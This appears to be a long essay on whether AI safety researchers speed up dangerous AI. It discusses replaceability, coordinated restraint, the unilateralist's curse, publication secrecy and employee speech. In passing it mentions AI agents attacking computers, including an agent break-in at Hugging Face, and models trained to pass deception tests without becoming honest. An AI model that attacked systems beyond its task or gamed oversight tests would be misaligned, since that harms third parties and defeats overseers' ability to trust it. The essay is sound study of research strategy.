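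The commenter who recommended capabilities jobs comes close to this mistake. The commenter's argument is that a good researcher makes a difference in safety because the replacement would be less skilled, while a good engineer speeds up nothing in capabilities because the replacement would do the job about as well. But if talented people are hard to replace in one kind of research, they are probably hard to replace in the other. George's case is different because his rival would be more productive in a job that George thinks nobody should do.

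Replaceability can also reduce the benefits of joining an AI company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that argues against joining the leading companies, praises some of their safety research but says one more researcher probably wouldn't improve the odds substantially. It also says the companies will probably use any safety work that can advance capabilities for that purpose. Applicants who say they would do no harm because they are replaceable have to explain why their safety work would still help.

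Some employees try to stay at AI companies without taking part in harmful work. In *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* (2026), Kabir advises them to refuse harmful tasks and see whether the company fires them. Kabir argues that resigning may make room for a person with less moral courage, while staying and refusing puts managers in an awkward position. One commenter had joined OpenAI determined not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, but considered this experience unusual and mentioned a relaxed manager and an existing reputation. Others expected companies to quietly sideline employees who refuse, and one thought respectable employees who stay are "acting as cover for the organization".

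Resigning can have effects that hiring a replacement does not undo. When the research engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and criticised its direction, the *Wall Street Journal* covered his departure. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This counts against 307th's claim that withdrawal weakens warnings. But people listened to Coxon, as they had to Kokotajlo, partly because he had worked at an AI company.

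### Choosing as if for everyone

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people who don't trust their own estimates should assume they are choosing on behalf of many others as well as themselves. He gives several reasons. Their choices help set the field's norms, and other people may copy them. People who reason alike will often decide alike, even if they never talk. Someone who was right about AI early may be right about other things too, and so have more influence than they expect. Underestimating one's influence is also worse than overestimating it, because someone who underestimates it is making a more important choice than they realize. Many people also share the moral intuition, associated with Kant, that we should act only in ways we could accept from everyone.

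Ngo thinks people who followed this rule would be much less likely to join an organisation they consider unethical in the hope of limiting its harm, or to race because they think they are "the good guys". He also expects them to prefer research that rewards deep investigation to projects that look slightly useful only while few people pursue them. He admits that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations, but would rather they applied it too often than too rarely.

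The result of applying Ngo's rule depends on whom the researcher is choosing for. If everyone able to build advanced AI refused, nobody would build it. But people who see no danger have no reason to refuse, so a worried researcher can at most choose for other worried people. Suppose they make up a tenth of the industry. If they all left, AI progress might slow by about a tenth, and nobody inside the companies would be left to object. 307th fears this outcome, and it looks more important under Ngo's rule because one worried researcher's decision to leave counts as a decision for all of them.

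The size of the worried group therefore matters a lot. When alignment researchers were the main people developing RLHF for language models, their joint refusal to work on it might have delayed ChatGPT considerably. Refusing together would have much less effect on a method that thousands of engineers at many companies already use. So the rule gives a stronger reason to hold back a new idea few people know about than to turn down an ordinary engineering job.

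### Purposes and side effects

307th quotes a request from Nate Soares of MIRI that people stop pushing AI capabilities forward. Soares called such work "highly anti-social" and said it contributed significantly to the destruction of everything he loved. His request applied only to people who advance capabilities directly and on purpose, not to those who do alignment research and regret that it sometimes improves capabilities. When readers questioned him, he added that he disagreed with some of the alignment researchers' trade-offs, but that much alignment research is probably intertwined with capabilities and he wasn't asking them to stop.

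One of those readers cited ARC Evals (later METR), whose tests of GPT-4 may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue tasks by itself. The reader guessed that the tests had brought such programs forward by a few weeks at most, because other people were building similar ones, and thought that the tests had done a lot of good. Soares's request would not cover this case, because the testers wanted to find out what the model could do, not to make it more capable.

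Another reader thought nobody would admit to being the kind of person Soares had in mind, since everyone could call their contribution a regrettable side effect. A third replied that many people openly believe faster AI is good. Soares expected some people to disguise capabilities research as alignment. Cases are harder to judge when someone deliberately speeds AI up as a means to safety, as Amodei did when he pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models partly so that alignment researchers could study them. Foot's example is a further complication, because she thought it would be wrong for the hospital to release the fumes even though it didn't want them.

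A comparison with war shows why the kind of work matters as well as the motive. An army medic saves soldiers who may return to the fighting, and might even prolong the war, but few people would blame the medic for that. A wounded person needs help whichever side deserves to win, and the medic doesn't make anyone's weapons more effective. An engineer who improves a weapon's targeting may also want to save lives, but the work can still lead to more deaths. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill ten civilians each. Better targeting reduces the deaths to four per strike, but commanders now feel able to order 300 strikes, so total civilian deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,200.

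RLHF resembles the targeting system more than the medic's work, because following instructions makes a model both safer and more useful, and companies then use it more. Investigating why an AI agent attacked somebody's computers looks more like treating the wounded, though that comparison may be too generous, since a company that learns how to repair such failures can sell its agents with more confidence. In the engineer's example, deaths would have fallen to 800 if commanders had ordered only 200 strikes, so the example doesn't show that every improvement backfires.

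### Restraint that others share

The costs that 307th describes arise because most people carry on when one person stops. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks for collective restraint instead. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the letter asks the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research everywhere at once.

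The letter's web page lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei and Schulman, both formerly of OpenAI. Schulman added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

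Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped than if both continued. In the invented example below, a higher number means a better result for the company that receives it.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
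| **A carries on** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A slows down alone, its payoff falls from 1 to 0 and B's rises from 1 to 4. An enforceable agreement would give both of them 3. A company can therefore want a rule that binds everyone and refuse to follow it alone without being hypocritical, just as a fisherman can support catch limits and keep fishing until they apply to the whole fleet. But these payoffs only apply if racing while the other company slows down is attractive. If a company believed that winning the race would probably destroy it along with everyone else, the 4 might become a 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as it could trust the other company to do the same, and a way to check that the other had slowed down might be enough without enforcement.

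Amodei now favours pacing, though he thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He also applies the replacement argument to countries, writing that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. One company can carry out part of his plan alone, and Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limiting the speed of progress would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Later, it would require an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

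Signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to stop working, so it is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. It also doesn't show whether the signatories were right to take their jobs. They have influence because they work at the companies, as 307th would predict, but some of them also helped to create the race they now want to slow. Individual refusals could still contribute to a wider agreement. Remmelt thinks it is limiting to treat choosing a job as a purely individual decision. He argues that if career advisers stopped recommending AI companies, a whole community might start to see the work as something to restrict. Another proposal is for employees to sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough of their colleagues have signed, so that nobody has to stop alone.

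### What follows from being responsible for omissions

If Rachels is right that people are as responsible for what they allow as for what they do, a researcher can't defend staying out of AI by saying that they did nothing. But a researcher who takes a job in AI also gives up other things they might have done, such as studying alignment at a university, helping a government write rules for AI companies, or warning the public without an employer to consider. On this view, they are responsible for those omissions as well as for any acceleration their work causes.

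Whether to stay out of AI work depends on the same estimates of benefit and acceleration as any other project, compared with what the researcher would do instead. Turning down a job that would have lowered the risk may make things worse if the researcher does nothing else about it, but it makes things better if they do research that lowers the risk more, even if a less careful person takes the job.

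When the estimates are too uncertain to favour either choice, people who agree with Rachels have no general reason to prefer acting to abstaining. Those who agree with Foot have some reason to abstain, because they think doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it.

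## Should these decisions be argued out in public?

A researcher who can't work out alone whether a project is likely to speed up AI can ask other people to check the estimates, and a public debate lets the most people do so. But people can't always discuss an idea's dangers without spreading the idea, and some of those who know most about AI could lose their jobs or influence by speaking publicly.

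### What openness can add

Critics with no stake in a project can find mistakes that its supporters overlook. Readers of Ngo's history of alignment research gave him facts that led him to withdraw an accusation against Amodei. A reader of Christiano's defence of RLHF noticed that human ratings had shaped both models Christiano was comparing. Neither correction required anyone to reveal a dangerous technique. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, add that people who expect to publish check and explain their findings more carefully.

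Other teams can also reuse the reasoning. For instance, the 2026 dispute over training AI for alignment research produced a distinction between datasets and general methods, and anyone planning a similar project can apply that distinction.

People outside the field also have a claim to be heard, since they would share the harm if dangerous AI arrived sooner. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, debate about AI safety has largely taken place among researchers, executives and the policymakers they can reach, while the vast majority of Americans do not want AI to continue on its current course. Most people can't estimate how many days sooner an interpretability method would bring advanced AI, but how much risk to accept in exchange for earlier medicines is partly a question of values, on which researchers have no special authority.

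### The unilateralist's curse

Conjecture gave the example of ten groups that could each release a harmful advance. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone wants what is best for the world and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

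If ten people instead voted and needed six in favour, the chance of approving the harmful project would be about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000. That figure holds only if their errors are independent, and people who read the same forums and trust the same experts may all make the same mistake. The table keeps each person's chance of error at 10% but varies how much of it comes from a mistake shared by all ten.

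| Source of the errors | At least one person proceeds | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| Half shared | 45% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

When half the risk is shared, voting still helps a lot, but it can't bring the chance of a wrong approval below 5%. A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so their majority amounts to a single opinion. If the other 10% follow many different gurus and all reach the opposite conclusion, their agreement may be better evidence.

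Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become more reluctant to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could share their evidence first, demand a larger expected benefit, or defer to the group. In one simple model, where people's estimates are typically wrong by about 1 unit, someone who alone can act should do so if they estimate a benefit above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1.

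Sometimes people can't consult each other without revealing the secret they need to discuss. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they imagine how everyone able to act would vote, and follow the majority. In 1974, American microbiologists coordinated more formally by agreeing to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference in February 1975 set guidelines for resuming them.

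Who is allowed to vote can decide the result. If only people able to release an AI advance may vote, the electorate leaves out everyone who never learned to do the work because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem but do not solve it.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, about 65% of good papers will be blocked. A secrecy rule that lets the most worried member of a group decide could suppress much useful safety research.

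Bostrom and colleagues admit that history offers little support for the principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that punishment, loyalty and ordinary conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule would mostly hold back progress. One reader replied that this may be true until a technology can do irreversible harm.

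Nobody can take back a published method. A mistaken opinion about whether the method is dangerous does less harm, and other people can correct it. The curse therefore gives a researcher more reason to consult others before releasing a method than to keep quiet about its risks.

### Why some researchers keep findings secret

MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default, partly because it is hard to foresee where a basic insight will lead. MIRI's *2018 Update* gives two examples. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large a rounding error could be, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI did not know which of these its own work would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

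MIRI's researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay in the room. Many had shied away from new ideas because they hadn't yet considered whether these might help capabilities research. At the retreats, they could put off that question until somebody wanted to release an idea. MIRI accepted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who studied the same problems. It also noted that the danger of publishing is smaller if advanced AI is close, since foundational ideas would have little time to influence how companies build it.

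Thomas Kwa worked on a MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023 and came to think it was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security), as he explains in the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Nate Soares, who loosely mentored the team, withheld most of his detailed ideas because they were close to capabilities insights, and the team needed his approval to pass on those he did share. Because the project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, its members struggled to tell which of their own insights derived from his, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. When they eventually talked to another alignment researcher, he pointed out many problems, and Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

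Kwa would have kept the work public until it produced something impressive, then made it private. Secrecy was only one reason the project achieved little. Others included inexperienced members and a shortage of concrete problems to work on. Outsiders can't easily judge MIRI's policy either. Commenting on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, Byrnes said that without knowing MIRI's secrets, he couldn't tell whether it had been too cautious.

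In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went further than MIRI and asked people to stop publishing almost all ideas and results about AI. Leake thinks people should publish only what helps alignment more than capabilities, and that almost nothing does. Far more people and money go into capabilities, and alignment research needs more time because more of its steps have to be done in sequence. Leake also rejects the excuse that one paper makes little difference, because many small effects add up. Trusted researchers could still share ideas privately, but Leake acknowledged that no system for this existed and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves.

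Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that ideas that greatly improve capabilities are hard to find. He said the field already has more proposals than anyone can test, so the valuable knowledge is which of them work. Researchers are slow to believe that an idea works without strong experiments or the endorsement of somebody they respect. He also thought that fear of discussing ideas, and even more of thinking about them, greatly harms alignment research. Another commenter said that people outside the leading companies often overestimate how new their ideas are, and may never find this out if they are too frightened to test them.

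A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's essay drew the opposite conclusion from the imbalance that worries Leake, arguing that because so few people work on interpretability, a publication can speed up their field much more than it speeds up capabilities research. Suppose 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, and a paper saves 50 of the interpretability researchers a day's work each. That advances their field by half a day. To advance capabilities research as much, the paper would have to save 5,000 people a day each. If, as Christiano guessed, speeding up capabilities does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety does good, then saving 500 of them a day each would cancel the benefit. The balance therefore depends on the share of capabilities researchers who can use the result, not just on how many there are.

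Soares expects that share to grow. He has publicly supported interpretability research, and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he thinks that if the field becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, its researchers will find serious capabilities improvements first, and will need to work in private by then. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would ideally like a large community whose members share findings freely with one another, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks keeping direct capabilities research private is much more important.

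Byrnes's rule is to keep an inevitable discovery private until somebody else publishes it. This requires less secrecy than Leake's rule, since alignment researchers lose the open use of an idea only until then. But a company might make the discovery and keep it secret, and Byrnes would then go on waiting after the danger had arrived. The rule also doesn't cover ideas that AI developers could do without.

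### Choosing what to publish, and for whom

Hobbhahn and Chan think there is no general answer to whether interpretability research should be published, and recommend choosing the audience to suit each finding. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release a preprint, or submit a paper to a conference. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small group working on similar problems. Wider publication mainly brings recruits, credibility and citations, and most of the extra readers will care more about capabilities than alignment.

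They consider basic discoveries about how networks work the riskiest to publish, because these can lead to major changes in how people design or train AI. Methods that only detect something inside a network seem safer, and another example of a known pattern carries very little risk. They also warn that, because a few findings have most of the effect, for good or harm, somebody who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about what a major one would do. Publishing tests for deception can do a different kind of harm, because companies may then train models to pass the tests without making the models honest.

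Interpretability research has had few known effects on AI capabilities so far. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads had been a core motivation, and they thought the study of particular networks had led to very few other capabilities gains. But they expect interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety. They tell beginners without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

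Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has said that the choice of research matters more than the choice to publish. If publishing a result would do harm, he thinks the researcher should probably have worked on something else. MIRI, by contrast, bases its policy on the view that some work is worth doing even though its results may have to stay private for years. It adopted the policy because researchers often can't tell at the start whether their work will be dangerous, which also makes Nanda's advice harder to follow.

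Secrecy may harm software the most. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn points out that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone who trained a network could easily look inside it. Someone who thinks interpretability will reveal little about dangerous systems would refuse that trade.

### The physicists who tried to stay silent

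The physicist Leo Szilard had believed since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. After news reached the United States in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split, he asked colleagues there and in France not to publish if they found that splitting also released neutrons. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not and published its measurements in March and April. Szilard and Fermi then published theirs. Within days of the April paper from Paris, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

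Efforts to keep fission research secret were more successful the following year. Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a promising material for a reactor, and he withheld the result at Szilard's urging. American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who held many of them back until after the war. In 1941 German physicists who had measured less pure graphite concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and their project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German project had many other problems.

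In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

Joseph Rotblat's case shows how a private judgement can change. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues. He later left the American bomb project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

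These physicists had advantages that AI researchers mostly lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, a handful of journals published most of the results, and war gave everyone on one side a reason to cooperate. The physicists also had a different aim from an alignment researcher who fears dangerous AI from any developer. Secrecy may have slowed their rivals, but the people who kept the secret went on to build the bomb. The alignment researcher has to worry about companies at home as well as rivals abroad.

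### Can the reasons be public if the details are not?

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not want to describe the weaknesses. They said that testing such abilities before releasing a model shows them what it can do and gives defenders time to act. They urged a faster move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

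Anthropic and OpenAI named no affected algorithm, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that they will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Network operators know what to do, but without these details they can't judge how serious the problem is. On December 2 three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The statement also left open whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures.

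Just over four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that affected no system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Even with the details public, some findings are harder to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone with the code can run the full attack on a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours and see whether it recovers secret keys. A computer-checked proof can help confirm the AES result, which is a subtle gain in speed, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right claim.

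A company could prove that it has a practical cryptographic attack, without revealing how it works, by breaking a new key that an outsider supplies. Nobody can prove in a similar way that an unpublished alignment idea would bring dangerous AI forward by a week. Even if outsiders see the evidence in confidence, the public still has to trust somebody's estimate. METR, for example, saw confidential evidence about Anthropic's pace of research before the company redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

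A team can usually say what kind of work it is withholding, how large it thinks the benefit and harm would be, and what would change its mind, but sometimes even that reveals too much. If Gao is right that knowledge of which ideas work is what's scarce, announcing that a certain kind of training works surprisingly well reveals much of the secret. Explaining the decision is safer when the reasons are general, such as that any company could copy the method cheaply.

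### What it costs to speak

Many of the people best placed to argue about acceleration work for AI companies. In 2025 Bagiński and Buteau called on employees who had joined to reduce the danger, and who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race, to say so publicly. They wanted employees with influence to press their companies to let staff do this without retaliation. They argued that everyone else should praise employees who speak out and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

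In the replies to *Safety researchers should take public stance*, Nanda declined to do so. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, and he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce his influence inside Google DeepMind. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees at such companies had joined in. He asked people to remember that he might simply disagree before they concluded that the company had corrupted him.

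Soares answered that the silence misleads people. When employees talk about risk but never say they would like everyone to stop, including their own employer, policymakers may conclude that the employees don't mean what they say. Soares had heard this from several elected officials. He thought that if even 12 respected people at one company stated this opinion, it could become easier for others to express.

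Nanda also described how companies limit what employees say. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and someone who causes embarrassing headlines may lose permission to give interviews. He considered most of this normal for a large organisation and did not expect a company to fire anyone for a single remark. He advised assuming that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. Soares was much more troubled, arguing that companies use alignment research to justify dangerous work, so a researcher who can discuss the research but not the danger helps to mislead the public.

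One employee who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that expressing such views inside the company had not done them much harm. An opponent of a pause still wanted OpenAI and its competitors to let employees argue for one. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but said that in hindsight there was often nothing specific worth fearing.

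In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

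The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI firm Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

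Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule to improve safety, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or which rule they broke. Its other employees therefore have little information to help them decide what they may tell an outside evaluator, and some will probably say less than the rules allow, even if the dismissals were justified. A company has good reasons to protect technical details, but here it was also deciding what outsiders could learn about its conduct.

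### Does public argument harden positions?

People who defend a project under their own names have a reputation to protect and an audience to persuade, and the research on motivated reasoning suggests that both could make them less accurate. MIRI noticed a similar pressure in its own work and encouraged its researchers to worry less about making ideas persuasive or easy to defend, so that they could follow the directions they found most promising.

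The exchanges over acceleration are more encouraging. Ngo retracted claims, Marks gave up the overhang argument, and Nanda and Soares found some common ground. Nanda supported the aim of changing opinion inside companies, and Soares agreed that for a little-known researcher, brave attempts to do this were probably even better than public statements. But these people chose to debate on a forum that rewards admitting mistakes, and nobody has measured how often such debates make participants or readers more stubborn.

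Agreement can be a problem too. If everybody hears a respected researcher's verdict before forming their own, ten independent judgements may become closer to one. In the example of the ten voters, this could raise the chance that a majority wrongly approves a harmful project from 0.015% to as much as 10%. One commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

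A debate can still be useful when neither side changes its mind. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the less committed students were more even-handed. A researcher who has not yet chosen a project, or an official with no history in the field, may be more even-handed too, and so may learn more from an argument between two stubborn experts than either expert does.

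## Which procedures could catch a biased judgement?

Even after a public debate, a biased team can choose friendly reviewers, stop looking once it has a welcome answer, or decide which results matter after seeing them. Understanding our biases does not cure them, as Seth Herd points out in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*. He says motivated reasoning had kept him from writing that article because he was afraid of writing it badly. Researchers have proposed several procedures that don't rely on people noticing their own bias.

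### Stating cruxes in advance

A crux is a belief that would change someone's decision if it turned out to be false. Before a project starts, the team can publish its cruxes, the evidence that would settle them and what it would do in response, then announce any later change of mind. This makes it harder to keep a conclusion while swapping the reasons for it. It may also help with what Herd calls "fake updates", in which new evidence leads people to revisit their favourite old arguments and count them again.

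There is some evidence from medicine that such commitments matter. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers then began to register their main outcome publicly in advance, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit on it. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

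Cruxes only help if they belong to the person making the decision. In the dispute over training AI for alignment research, the critic's crux was whether anyone could improve one narrow skill without improving others, while the defender's decision rested more on how little a small team could add to companies' own work. An experiment could therefore change the critic's mind without changing the project. The defender would need a different crux, such as whether any small team has recently found a general improvement that the companies had missed.

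A team can defeat the procedure by choosing a crux that nobody can test or a threshold that its work will never reach. For example, a promise to stop if a method doubles a model's programming score does very little to constrain the team.

### Looking back at finished projects

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo urges people to demand honest public conversations about what past projects did and what their members should have done instead. He wants people to consider a researcher's willingness to have these conversations when they decide whom to work for, fund or associate with. He doesn't want a central body to pass judgement, because he thinks no institution in the field is reliable enough.

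Retrospectives can correct the belief that a favourite kind of work has usually gone well. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 people and estimated that well-run debriefings improve performance by about 20% to 25%. But people in such studies can usually see how a task turned out, while an alignment team still has to guess what would have happened without its project.

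Whoever writes a retrospective also decides what to leave out, as Ngo complained about Christiano's account of RLHF. Employees have an extra reason to omit things. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from the years when Christiano worked there. He calls this very normal, but thinks that as a result Christiano's good reputation lent support to the company's strategy. A team could reduce the problem by setting the date of its retrospective at the start of a project and asking a critic to write part of it. It should keep to that date even if the project fails, since otherwise people will mostly read about projects that became famous.

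### Inviting criticism

The critic in the same dispute recommended that people doing risky safety research let others criticise their plans thoroughly, and in public unless the idea itself is dangerous to share. They should also decide in advance how they will handle dangerous findings. A team that has just discovered an impressive technique badly wants to believe it can publish, so it should set the rule before it has any results. The critic warned that even vague details can let others reproduce a technique. The rule therefore needs to cover conversations and grant applications as well as papers.

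Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people in group discussions thought better when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. The role-playing tended to make people think of more support for their original view. A team that asks a friendly colleague to find problems may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

People can also catch some bias on their own. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the 1979 experiment in which people judged studies of the death penalty. Telling one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. They told another group to ask, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. This group no longer favoured studies that agreed with their own views.

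A similar method reduced bias among professionals but did not remove it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and mentioned either a high or a low value before asking what it was worth. Estimates averaged 3,563 marks after the high value and 2,520 after the low one. When the researchers first asked for reasons that value might be wrong, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, so the gap shrank from 1,043 marks to 347.

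An alignment team could ask whether it would believe its own estimate of acceleration if a rival company had proposed the same project, but it might make only a token effort. Herd notes that in Taber and Lodge's study of political arguments, participants spent only about half a thought per argument on making the best case for the other side. Asking the team for a long list of reasons it could be wrong may also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable, apparently because they found the task difficult.

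### Rivals who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on a test before they see its results, often with a neutral person's help. This stops each side from testing only the weakest version of the other's view.

One collaboration resolved a dispute about income and happiness. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in reports that 33,391 working Americans gave at random moments through a phone app. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000, but only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. The 2010 study's questions could not distinguish well between degrees of happiness, so the study had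 really measured unhappiness.

An attempt to resolve disagreement about AI risk achieved much less. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) brought together 22 forecasters and experts. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

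The happiness dispute was easier because the answer was already in the data. A disagreement over whether training on philosophy improves a model's programming is more like that dispute than like a forecast for 2100, so it's a better subject for a collaboration. The two sides would still need to agree beforehand what size of gain counts as large, or each could say the result supported its view. A team could also choose an opponent who doesn't understand the strongest objections.

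### Would you want every developer to have it?

Sam Marks proposes asking whether you would be glad for every AI developer to have your work. The test is for people who judge a project by what their own employer will do with it. Researchers who trust their company may picture only a safer product, but techniques leak, employees change jobs and competitors copy. To answer the question, they have to consider both the safety benefits and the acceleration that would follow if everyone used the work.

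The answer still depends on one's view of acceleration. A speaker in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* wanted safety techniques to be so good that every developer would choose them, and gave RLHF as the model because developers who don't use it are at a disadvantage. The speaker argued that people who want to misuse AI will look for the most vulnerable system, so safe design has to spread to many developers in several countries. RLHF passes easily on that view. Oliver Habryka, who blames RLHF for much of the race that followed ChatGPT, would presumably fail it because it gives developers that advantage.

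Some valuable work should fail the test. A list of weaknesses in the safeguards that contain an AI would help a company fix them, but few people would want every developer to have that list. Failing the test may therefore be a reason to restrict access to the work rather than abandon it.

### Sealing an idea

The proposal to post a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea relies on a function such as SHA-256, which turns a document of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string. When the researcher reveals the document, anyone can run the function on it and check that the result matches the string posted earlier. Adding random characters to the document before hashing stops outsiders from guessing the text of a short document and checking their guess against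 the posted string.

A match proves only that somebody had written the text by a certain date. The idea may have been one of many untested ones that sounded promising, and the researcher may have privately told a company about it.

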